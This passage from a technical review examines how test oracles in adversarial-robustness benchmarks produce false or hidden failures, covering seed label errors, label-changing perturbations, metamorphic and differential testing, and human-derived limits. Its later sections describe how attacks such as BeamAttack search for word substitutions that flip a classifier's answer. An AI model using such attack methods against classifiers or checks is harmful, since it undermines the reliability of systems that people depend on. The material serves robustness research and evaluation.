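of the reported failures. The ceiling is reached only if every mislabelled seed produces a false failure. The robust accuracies below come from *VanillaBench*, and the calculation assumes that the images used in those tests have the same error rate as the full test set.

| Test set and network | Label errors | Robust accuracy | Largest share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 0.54% | 75.28% | 2.2% |
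| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 0.8% | 75.28% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 networks | 0.54% | 53.44% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks | 5.83% | 46.69% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks | 12% | 46.69% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 networks | 20% | 46.69% | 37.5% |

Wrong seed labels explain almost none of the reported failures on CIFAR-10, but they could explain up to about a fifth on ImageNet. The 37.5% also includes many images whose given label is correct but not the only correct one. Adding every image that Volkov and colleagues gave several labels puts about 43% of ImageNet in doubt and raises the upper bound to 80%, which is too loose to be very useful.

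The true share is probably well below these ceilings, because some mislabelled seeds hide a real failure instead of producing a false one. However, the ceiling rises as networks become more robust. A CIFAR-10 network with 98% robust accuracy would fail on 2% of images, and the same 0.54% of wrong labels could account for up to 27% of those failures.

### What each remedy does to the rate

Suppose a test has 1,000 seeds, 24 of them mislabelled (all counts are invented). The network misclassifies 80 of the 976 correctly labelled seeds, and the search finds altered versions of 300 more that it also misclassifies. The network classifies 12 of the mislabelled seeds correctly, but the program counts these as failures before any search because the output differs from the label. For the other 12, the network gives the same wrong digit as the label. The search alters 8 of these so that the network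 gives the correct digit, and the program counts them as failures too, for a total of 400.

For the remedies that need a new search, we assume that the search succeeds on 4 of any 12 mislabelled seeds whose starting answer now counts as correct.

| Remedy | Failures | Seeds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,000 | 40.0% |
| Relabel all 24 and search again | 396 | 1,000 | 39.6% |
| Drop all 24 | 380 | 976 | 38.9% |
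| Accept either the old or the new label | 388 | 1,000 | 38.8% |
| Start only from seeds the network gets right, by the old labels | 308 | 908 | 33.9% |

Correcting the labels of the starting examples removes false failures and exposes hidden ones, so the failure rate can rise or fall. The tester has to repeat the search for adversarial inputs on the relabelled examples, because the original search was for inputs that moved the network's prediction away from the wrong label.

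Dropping a seed makes sense when reviewers cannot agree on its label, but a strict rule can remove most of a test set and change what it measures. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet images that most of the 66 classifiers had got wrong, and kept only those on which both relabelling projects found only the labelled class. This left 444 images and raised the average accuracy of a separate group of models from 22% to 44%.

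Accepting any of several labels suits images with several objects, provided that every accepted label is right. Keeping a wrong original label can only raise accuracy. Guo tested this on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed on. When he added corrected labels and kept the originals, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only classes that annotators had found in the image, and left out images with none, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, 26% of the predictions previously marked wrong became correct, but 13% of those previously marked correct became wrong because the predicted objects were not in the images.

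Starting only from seeds where the network's prediction matches the label lowers the rate most in this example, but mainly because it excludes the 80 genuine errors on unaltered images. It keeps the 12 mislabelled seeds on which the network predicts the same wrong label, and 8 of those become false failures. The result is an attack success rate, which is usually measured on different seeds for different networks.

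Checking only the labels behind reported failures saves time, but it misses mislabelled seeds on which the network keeps giving the same wrong answer as the label. The example has 4 such seeds. A tester who relabelled only the other 20 would report 39.2% instead of 39.6%. The tester can estimate how common these errors are by checking a random sample of all the seeds, including those with no reported failure.

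## When a small perturbation changes the right answer

Most robustness benchmarks assign the label y of a seed image x to every image x′ within the perturbation budget ε. They don't account for cases where y is correct for x but wrong for x′.

This label-copying rule assumes that small changes do not affect people. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), for example, treats human vision, which "is unaffected by small perturbations of its input", as proof that accurate and robust classifiers can exist. That is true of most small changes, but an adversarial search looks for the most damaging one.

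### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, provide the best evidence for the rule. For every training image in four datasets, they found the closest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Typical budget | Smallest distance between differently labelled images | Half of that distance |
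|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| Street View House Numbers | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Among the 73,257 images of house numbers, one appeared twice with different labels and another was extremely noisy. Excluding these, any two images with different labels differ by at least 24 levels out of 255 in some colour value.

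The last column matters because the search can start from either image. If two seeds with different labels were less than 2ε apart, an altered image could lie within the budget of both, and the label-copying rule would give it two different labels. In all four datasets the budget is less than half the distance, so the rule never gives one image two labels.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists for data of this kind. It measures the distance from an image to the nearest example of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. A seed is then at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Changing the seed by less than r changes each distance by less than r, so its own class is still less than r away, every other class is more than r away, and the answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10,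 r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

But the rule can be consistent and still be wrong. The proof assumes that every image near a 5 is a 5, and the measurements cover only images already in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that differently labelled images might lie closer together in the full population, but argue that such images must be rare because none turned up in the test sets. Their rarity is reassuring for photographs that arrive by chance, but much less so for a search that can construct a rare image on purpose.

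The ℓ∞ distance between two images also depends only on the colour value that differs most. Two photographs are far apart if one has a bright spot in the background where the other has a dark one, whatever they show. The distance between two real photographs is therefore a poor guide to how far one of them must change before people read it differently.

### Digits that change while the model's answer does not

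Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small perturbations that change the correct label of MNIST digits. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for altering the test digit within a limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit.

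Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. People had little trouble labelling the unaltered digits, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100.

The table shows how often the label changed, and how often three models then gave the same new label as people. The model figures cover only the digits that the program successfully changed.

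| | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label changed, automated search | 21% | 37% |
| Label changed, edited by hand | 26% | 88% |
| Ordinary network agrees with the new label | 33% | 51% |
| Network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agrees | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust model, agrees | 0% | 8% |

The model percentages come from only 21 and 37 digits, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between the ordinary network and the robust ones is large, however, and it also appeared when the search changed as few pixels as possible, each by any amount. That search altered the label of 55 of 100 digits, typically by changing about 25 of the 784 pixels.

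The result at 0.3 shows that distance measurements can miss perturbations that change the correct label. A budget of 0.3 passes the test that Yang and colleagues propose because it is below 0.369, half the smallest distance between MNIST digits with different labels. But a classifier that gave the seed's label to every input within that budget would be wrong about all 21 changed digits.

In these images, the correct label changes but the model's answer does not. Tramèr and colleagues call them invariance-based adversarial examples. They use "sensitivity-based" for the usual kind, in which the model's answer changes but the correct label is supposed to stay the same. A search that copies the original label to the perturbed image counts each invariance-based example as a success for the model.

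### How a certified model can be wrong

Some models come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given seed. No search can find a counterexample to a certificate, but doubts about the test may remain. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model whose developers had proved that it would keep the correct MNIST label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4.

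On the 100 digits that the program altered at that budget, the model gave the seed's label 96% of the time, much as its certificate implied, but its answers matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, they matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The proof correctly establishes that the model's answer on x′ equals y, the label of the seed, but it does not establish that y is the right answer for x′. Where people read x′ as another digit, the certificate guarantees that the model is wrong.

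The 88% figure for hand-edited digits also shows how misleading the certified score is. For 88% of the seeds, an attacker could alter the digit within the budget until a reader who always agrees with the forty people correctly gave a new answer, and the benchmark would count that as a failure. This reader's robust accuracy would be at most 12%, compared with at least 87% for the certified model.

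A model that ignores such obvious changes can still do well on ordinary MNIST digits because they are centred, straightened and clean, so crude cues work better on them than on handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in this dataset and still works after changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but models trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

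### No budget suits every image

A smaller budget would avoid many of these problems, but the right size differs from image to image because the smallest change that alters the correct label is different for each seed. The label-copying rule is safe below that size, but above it the rule can report correct answers as failures. Training a model to satisfy the rule there teaches it to give wrong answers.

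The size of a change doesn't show whether it matters. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, and the straight-line distance between the two images was 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch clearly recognisable. A perturbation budget of 19 therefore allows a change that should alter the answer, while a much smaller budget excludes noise that a good classifier should ignore.

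A better measure of distance cannot easily solve this. To be fully reliable, it would have to place every picture of a goldfinch closer to a given goldfinch picture than any picture of something else. Anyone with such a measure could correctly classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing the measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

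Their experiments used perturbation budgets about ten times the CIFAR-10 standard of 8/255. For photographs they had only scattered evidence, including one study in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images. That left open whether the standard budget was small enough to keep the right answer unchanged.

### The 2,629 images that fooled a leading network

Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, against their best CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly and failed on 2,629. It misclassified about 630 of those even without an attack, since its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%.

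Three members of the research team then classified all 2,629 altered images at their own pace. They assigned each image to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the altered images as a fourth rater.

The people chose the original label for about 64% of the altered images on average, and GPT-4 for 44%. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, so the researchers needed a rule for deciding when the original label still applied. They called an image valid if either of these held:

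- at least two of the four raters chose the original label;
- one of the three people chose it with high confidence.

By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 28%, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images (roughly 280), most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues inspected these images, which they call deceptive, and saw clear pictures of the wrong class, with features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

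"Invalid" here refers only to the original label. Under Riccio and Tonella's definition, a deceptive image that everyone confidently calls a dog is still a valid input, and its correct label is now "dog". An ambiguous image is invalid in both senses.

Either way, the reported failure is false. If the raters judged correctly, about 72% of the failures reported for this network were genuine. Leaving out the invalid images would raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Wrong seed labels can account for only 2% or 3% of the failures of a CIFAR-10 network this robust.

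### Human accuracy and the predicted limit

The researchers also used the ratings to estimate how well people would do on the whole benchmark. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. Adding the roughly 1,675 others that the average person got right gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

They had already arrived at a similar number by a different route. After training more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated data, they fitted a formula for the loss under attack,

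L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. In the main version of the formula, assuming perfect training images, E is 0.48. The researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy turns this into a limit of 89.8%.

This close match is weaker evidence than it looks. A second version of the formula fits the same experiments with an E of 0.52, and the same conversion then gives 86.8%. Both versions extrapolate from networks with robust accuracy below 75%. Both also describe a simpler attack, which tends to leave accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

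Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. The distance measurements contradict this if "impossible" means that no such classifier can exist. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are so far apart that the nearest-example classifier would keep the recorded label on every altered image. It would still answer "horse" even when the alteration makes people see a dog. The 90% limit is more plausible as a limit on networks that classify images roughly as people do, and a score well above it would be suspicious.

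### How much weight the 727 can bear

There were only three raters, all from the team whose hypothesis they were testing. They knew that the altered images had fooled the network, which could have made them quicker to see something odd. Tramèr and colleagues' ratings are more trustworthy because they used forty people and mixed in unaltered digits, but their dataset was easier. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their human study was small and have published some of the images as an online quiz.

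The count of 727 depends on the validity rule. If four raters guessed at random among ten classes, there would be about a 5% chance that at least two chose the original label. If they could tell that the picture showed an animal and guessed among the six animal classes, the chance would rise to 13%. Some images therefore count as valid by luck. The rule also accepts an image that two raters call a horse and two confidently call a dog. Under a stricter rule, such as requiring most raters to choose the original label confidently, more images would have been invalid.

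Some of the images were hard to classify before the attack. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered versions, so they must have got more than a tenth of the unaltered images wrong too. By that reckoning, around a third of the gap between 90.46% and 100% comes from images that were already hard. This is plausible because the 2,629 images include those that the network misclassified even without the attack. These hard images may also account for some of the 727, whose labels would then be doubtful for reasons unrelated to the attack.

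The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes 90.46% an upper bound. People sometimes misread ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and nobody checked how they would read these altered ones. The alterations may have changed what some of the images show while the network's answer stayed the same, as happened with the MNIST digits. The benchmark counts such images as successes, so reviewing only the reported failures cannot reveal them. Bartoldson and colleagues also point out that the attacks targeted their network. Images designed to mislead these particular people would presumably have lowered human accuracy further.

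These weaknesses do not cast doubt on the main finding that, at least for this network, the label-copying rule fails on a substantial number of CIFAR-10 images at the standard budget, though the exact share is uncertain. Even the drop from unaltered to altered images, which does not depend on the validity rule, was at least 21% for each of the three people.

The network is also still close to the best available. *VanillaBench* gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on the RobustBench leaderboard. *MeanSparse* (2024) gives 78.21% for a modified version of the same network, but that test used a single 50-step gradient attack instead of AutoAttack, so the figures are not comparable.

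### Why attacks on robust networks mislead people more

Most early adversarial images did not mislead people who looked at them properly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had to work hard to produce an effect on people. They attacked ten ordinary networks at once, blurred the networks' inputs to imitate the human eye, allowed changes of 32/255, and showed the images to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each.

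Under those conditions, the changes did influence people. In one test, people had to choose between two classes, neither of which was in the image. For instance, they might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the class the alteration targeted more often than chance. People also made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when the researchers had flipped it vertically before adding it, so the errors came from the particular pattern of the changes and not just from poorer image quality.

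Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they had fooled people or changed the true class. They conclude that people were fooled, because viewers with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. It is sensible to treat the unhurried judgement as correct and the hurried one as a mistake. But the raters of the CIFAR-10 images had as long as they liked and still saw other objects. There is no better human judgement to use instead of theirs, so the simplest conclusion is that the label has changed.

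The difference probably comes from the networks under attack. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary network with three networks of the same design trained on adversarial images. They used each network to alter photographs from nine animal classes by a straight-line distance of up to 30, then asked people to name the animal.

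Changes guided by the ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but those guided by one of the robust networks led people to choose a class other than the original photograph's about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named that animal in 60% of cases, compared with about 11% by chance. The photographs appeared for only 200 milliseconds, but the disruption was much the same in follow-up tests with viewing times up to 800 milliseconds.

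An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that predict the label in its training data but mean nothing to people. An attack can exploit those patterns without changing the visible object. Adversarial training penalizes the network for relying on them, so it depends more on edges, textures and shapes that are harder to disturb. An attack then has to alter those features, which people also use, to change the network's answer. This explanation fits the images Bartoldson and colleagues examined, in which AutoAttack had altered edges, textures and colours in the important parts of the picture. Gaziv and colleagues show that the effect exists, but they did not test this mechanism directly.

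In one of their control conditions, they blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same distance of 30, instead of using a network to choose the change. People's answers hardly changed. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, so 30 seems a modest step between them. Yet a robust network could find a different change of that size that altered what most people saw. The distance to the nearest real photograph of another class is therefore a poor guide to how close the nearest altered image that people would assign to that class might be.

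More robust networks do not always affect people more strongly. The network trained against changes of up to 3 misled people most efficiently, slightly ahead of the one trained against changes of up to 10 and far ahead of the one trained against changes of up to 1. Networks trained with an ℓ∞ budget, the kind Bartoldson and colleagues used, were much less effective than those trained with a straight-line budget.

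The changes were also larger than those in standard benchmarks. At the resolution of these photographs, moving every colour value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, gives a straight-line distance of about 6, and moving each by 8/255 gives about 12. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that ImageNet benchmarks contain many false failures, but it means we can't infer that people would resist attacks on robust networks from their resistance to attacks on ordinary ones.

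People may also disagree with one another about these images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a method for generating images near the point where a network's answer changes, on the hypothesis that different people will see different things in them. There may be no single label that people would give such an image.

The share of false failures depends on the network as well as the budget. An undefended network fails on nearly every seed after changes that people hardly notice, so copying the seed's label produces few false failures. A highly robust network has fewer genuine failures to find, so a larger share of the reported failures come from perturbations that change what the picture shows. Copying the label is therefore likely to understate how far the best networks are ahead of weaker ones, and a tester who has checked the practice on one network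 should check it again before using it on a more robust one.

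## Transformations that should leave the answer unchanged

Copying the seed's label works only if the label is correct. Some oracles don't need labels because they compare the system's answer on an altered input with its answer on the original, or with the answers of other systems. These oracles still rely on assumptions about the correct answer, and a search can also find inputs that violate those assumptions.

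### Rules that connect two answers

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) illustrates metamorphic relations with a program p that adds two numbers. For any a and b, p(a, b) must equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0). A tester can check this without knowing the sum of a and b.

In general, let f be the system, and let T(x, q) be the input x after a transformation with setting q, such as an angle of rotation. A metamorphic relation requires

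R(f(x), f(T(x, q)))

to hold for every valid x and every permitted q, where R is a relation between two outputs. For a classifier, R usually means that the two answers must be the same.

Suppose a transformation preserves the true label, so that c(T(x, q)) = c(x). If the classifier gives different answers for x and T(x, q), at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true label. But the test doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a classifier that makes the same mistake on both inputs passes. If the transformation changes the true label, different answers don't show that the classifier made a mistake.

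Rotating a handwritten 6 shows each of these cases. The network's answers are invented, and it reads the upright 6 correctly.

| Rotation | What people see | Network's answer | Verdict of the relation | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 6 | 6 | pass | pass |
| 15° | 6 | 0 | failure | failure |
| 90° | 6 or 9, lying on its side | 9 | failure | no correct answer |
| 180° | 9 | 9 | failure | pass |
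| 180° | 9 | 6 | pass | failure |

One remedy is to permit only small rotations. Another is to change the rule for a half-turn so that a 0 or an 8 should keep its label, a 6 should become a 9, and a 9 should become a 6. The tester applies this rule only when the network classifies the upright digit as one of those four. Under the new rule, an upside-down 6 passes if the network labels it "9" and fails if the network labels it "6".

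### A steering angle with a tolerance

Tian and colleagues used metamorphic relations to test three neural networks, named Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, from a self-driving-car competition. Each network receives camera images and predicts a steering angle. The researchers altered the images by changing the brightness and contrast, by blurring, shifting, stretching or rotating them, and by adding artificial rain and fog. If these changes are mild enough, they should not greatly affect how far a driver turns the wheel.

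Requiring exactly the same angle would produce many false failures, because a car can safely steer at slightly different angles. They therefore used a tolerance:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

Here θₜ is the angle that the network predicts for the altered image, and θ̂ is the human label for the original. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses λ. This version does need a label, and in effect it applies the original image's label to the altered image while allowing some error around it.

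The tolerance can be generous. The networks' outputs run from −1 to 1, with 1 representing 25 degrees. The mean squared error was 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. If those figures are on the same scale, setting λ to 5 allows Chauffeur a squared error of 0.30, or about 14 degrees, and Epoch a squared error of 0.50, or about 18 degrees. The least accurate network can therefore make the largest errors before the test reports a failure.

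The choice of λ largely determines how many failures the tool finds. These counts cover all three networks:

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 2 | 6,778 | 6,503 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

With λ at 5, the tool reported 6,339 failures, including 820 from a search that combined several changes. The researchers inspected them and judged 130 to be false, a precision of 98%. They describe this inspection as subjective and approximate, and they were judging their own tool. About 8% of the reports were false for simple changes, but under 1% were for fog. Rambo in fog accounted for 4,112 of the reports, or 65%. These may well be one weakness counted thousands of times, so the 98% is weak evidence of how the rule would do on a different mix of failures.

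One of the false reports came from shifting an image by 50 pixels in each direction. A sideways shift can make the car appear to have drifted in its lane, so the correct response may be to steer back. Large rotations cause a similar problem. To exclude such cases, Tian and colleagues kept a simple change only if the network's average error on the altered images stayed close to its average error on the originals.

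This filter can hide serious defects. If a network steers badly on nearly every slightly rotated image, its average error rises, so the filter discards that rotation and the genuine failures it caused. The manual inspection covered only reported failures, so it gives no estimate of how many the tool missed.

### Disagreement between models

Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and compares their outputs. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) cites a finding that 5% to 27% of the test oracles for deep-learning libraries use this method. It suits libraries because two correct implementations of the same calculation should return nearly the same number.

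*DeepXplore* (2017) extends the method to trained networks. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), the tool changes an input by gradient ascent to make the networks disagree and to activate as many of their neurons as possible, much as ordinary software tests try to run every line of code. Users can restrict the search to particular changes, such as different lighting or a covered patch. *DeepXplore* reports thousands of errors in tests of 15 networks on five datasets, found without labelling the altered inputs by hand.

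If an image has exactly one correct label, two networks that give it different labels can't both be right. But the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, which *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) lists among the method's main problems. A majority vote doesn't settle the question, since two networks may misclassify a digit that a third classifies correctly.

Sometimes neither network is wrong, because the image has two correct labels or none. A change in lighting preserves the label only up to a point. DeepXplore's lighting operation turned some seeds almost completely white, which left them with no correct label.

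The method also misses every input on which all the networks give the same wrong answer. Adding networks helps only if their errors differ.

### When the whole panel is wrong

Suppose three networks each misread 10% of digits. If their errors were independent and each wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, all three would give the same wrong answer with probability

0.1³ × (1/9)² ≈ 0.000012,

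or about once in 81,000 images. Agreement would then be excellent evidence. But suppose instead that 4% of the images contain an unusual style of 7 that all three networks read as a 1. The panel is then unanimously wrong on at least 4% of images, more than 3,000 times as often. Adding more networks with the same blind spot would not reduce that figure.

Networks that learn from the same data are likely to share errors. All 66 of Guo's classifiers misclassified some of the same correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, though they did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

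Programs can share errors too. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that language models wrote for programming-competition problems. Each test consists of an input and an expected output, and a common shortcut is to take the expected output from one program that the competition has accepted. But if the problem forbids the input, that program may return something arbitrary, and any program that returns something else will seem faulty.

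Liang and colleagues chose their tests using one accepted program. They then ran the other accepted programs on the same inputs and removed a test if any of them crashed or disagreed. One method mutated existing inputs to catch more faulty programs. When only one accepted program was used to judge the tests, mutation raised the share of faulty programs caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points across four comparisons. After the tests that failed the check against the other programs were removed, the change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.2.

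Two doctoral students then reviewed 300 of the inputs that the panel had rejected, without knowing how the programs had behaved. Liang and colleagues estimate from these reviews that both students would judge 94.41% of the rejected inputs invalid and 3.60% valid. Disagreement among the programs was therefore a good but imperfect sign of an invalid input. The students did not review inputs on which the programs agreed, so the audit can't show how often the whole panel was wrong. Liang and colleagues warn that accepted programs may share hidden defects.

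### Setting the limit from human performance

Testers often choose the limit of a transformation by eye, but they can also measure it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, started from the principle that if a change does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's. They ran experiments to measure how large a change can be before it affects people's decisions.

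The first step was to measure the size of a change in a way that works for different images and transformations. The same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark photograph and hide one in a bright photograph, so the brightness setting itself is a poor measure. Hu and colleagues combined two existing formulas. One, called VSNR, estimates whether people could notice the change at all. The other, VIF, compares the visual quality of the altered image with that of the original. It equals 1 if there is no loss and exceeds 1 if the change improves the image. Their measure of visual change, Δᵥ, is

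- 0, if the change is invisible or improves the image;
- 1 − VIF, otherwise.

About 2,000 online participants then looked at photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of eight transformations, and five people judged every image. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

To find the limit for one transformation, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δᵥ, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They set a second limit in the same way, at the point where people's answers on the altered and original images agreed less often than they did when the changes were barely visible.

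| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy limit | ImageNet, agreement limit | CIFAR-10, accuracy limit | CIFAR-10, agreement limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Each limit sets a test. For frost on ImageNet, the first test requires a network to be at least as accurate on images with a Δᵥ of up to 0.84 as on the originals. The second requires its answers to be as stable for changes of up to 0.91 as for barely visible ones. This stability test is a metamorphic relation that applies to a rate instead of single images, and it needs no labels.

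None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, recognised cars with 99.57% accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs and 99.07% on frosted ones. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell further, from 99.56% to 95.67%.

ImageNet-C, a common benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, includes brightness changes beyond the range that people tolerated, so some of the failures found with it may be false. Its frost, blur and random noise stop short of the human limit, so it leaves out changes that a network ought to handle.

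This kind of limit applies only to the task and images used to measure it. Frost that leaves a car recognisable, for example, might hide the markings that distinguish two breeds of dog. On the other hand, people given longer than 200 milliseconds could probably cope with larger changes. Hu and colleagues got similar curves when they repeated the analysis on random subsets containing 60% of the images. But the agreement limit for contrast is 0.28 on ImageNet and 0.86 on the blurrier CIFAR-10, which suggests some of the estimates are noisy.

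The limits also describe averages. Even if people do as well on a group of altered images as on the originals, a few of the altered images may have become unreadable. A tester can fairly hold the network to the human rate, but each reported failure still needs its own check.

Δᵥ does not suit rotation, because VIF assumes that the change weakens the image or adds noise. For the digits, a tester could instead use the angle as the measure, show people 6s and 9s rotated by different amounts, and set the limit at the angle where they begin to confuse the two.

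### A small check on geometric masks

It takes less work to choose a transformation first and then check that people can still do the task. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on several kinds of altered image, including photographs covered by a semi-transparent geometric pattern. The study set no perturbation budget, so it needed other evidence that the pattern preserved the label.

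Six people classified photographs from ten clearly different ImageNet classes, with no time limit. The test used 25 photographs at each of four levels, from no pattern to a strong one. Average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. Five models chose from the same ten classes, and most of them often did much worse than the people, even at the weakest visible level.

This is good evidence that the pattern usually leaves the object recognisable, but the sample is small. Six people and 25 photographs give 150 answers per level. If the pattern made the object in one of the 25 photographs unrecognisable to everyone, average accuracy could still be 96%, so the check can't rule out a false-failure rate of a few per cent. It also covered only one version of the pattern and ten easy classes, whereas the main experiments used all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

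### When one word changes the meaning

Text has no equivalent of moving every colour value in an image by a barely visible amount. The smallest possible change is often a whole word, and one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. If a search replaces "confirmed" with "denied" in "The minister confirmed the report", the sentence is still grammatical but makes the opposite claim.

Despite this, many text attacks rely on automatic measures of similarity to keep the meaning intact. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, describe one such attack in detail. BeamAttack looks for small changes to a text that make a misinformation classifier change its answer. In one version, it first ranks the words by importance,

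I(w) = o(S) − o(S without w),

where o is the classifier's score for the correct label and S is the text. A word is important if hiding it lowers that score a lot.

For each important word, a language model trained to fill in missing words suggests replacements that fit the context. The attack can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. It keeps several promising versions of the text, changes another word in each, and discards all but the best. Once it has found enough versions that change the classifier's answer, it selects the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original.

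The attack did very well on automatic measures. On a fact-checking dataset, it changed the answer of a classifier trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust nearly 100% of the time. The altered texts scored 0.84 out of 1 for similarity of meaning and 0.97 for similarity of spelling. The attack's combined score in this test was higher than those of the three other attacks compared.

Human raters, by contrast, found that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's outputs preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues report that these were the lowest scores in that round of the competition they had entered. The sample came entirely from the fact-checking dataset, and 96% of it targeted the hardened classifier, so the percentages may not apply to other tasks or classifiers.

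Some of the 63% may be genuine failures, because a false claim can change its meaning and still be false, in which case the classifier's new answer may be wrong. The 30% that were nonsense have no correct label, unless the specification gives one for unintelligible text. If the seeds' labels were right, then between 7% and 70% of the sample are genuine failures. To narrow this range, the raters would also have had to judge whether the label still applied.

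Fazla and colleagues suspect that the gap-filling model caused many of the changes in meaning. It chooses words that fit the context, and antonyms often fit as well as synonyms. A grammar check would miss many of these changes. Of the 2,130 single-word replacements examined across all five tasks, 44% left every word's part of speech unchanged. The researchers attribute much of the nonsense to deleted words.

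### Language models as checkers

In 2026, some researchers used language models to check whether an altered input keeps its label, which is a different task from grading the free-text answer of the system under test. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose an option, judge a statement or give a score. It gave each altered question to two outside language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without showing them the reference label. An attack passed the check only if both models gave the reference answer.

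The researchers made 10,093 altered texts from 1,332 examples, using a model called Jev to guide the search, and then tried the same texts on five other models. The table shows the share of examples for which at least one altered text produced a wrong answer, counting only examples the model had originally answered correctly.

| Model | All reported failures | Failures that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
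| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

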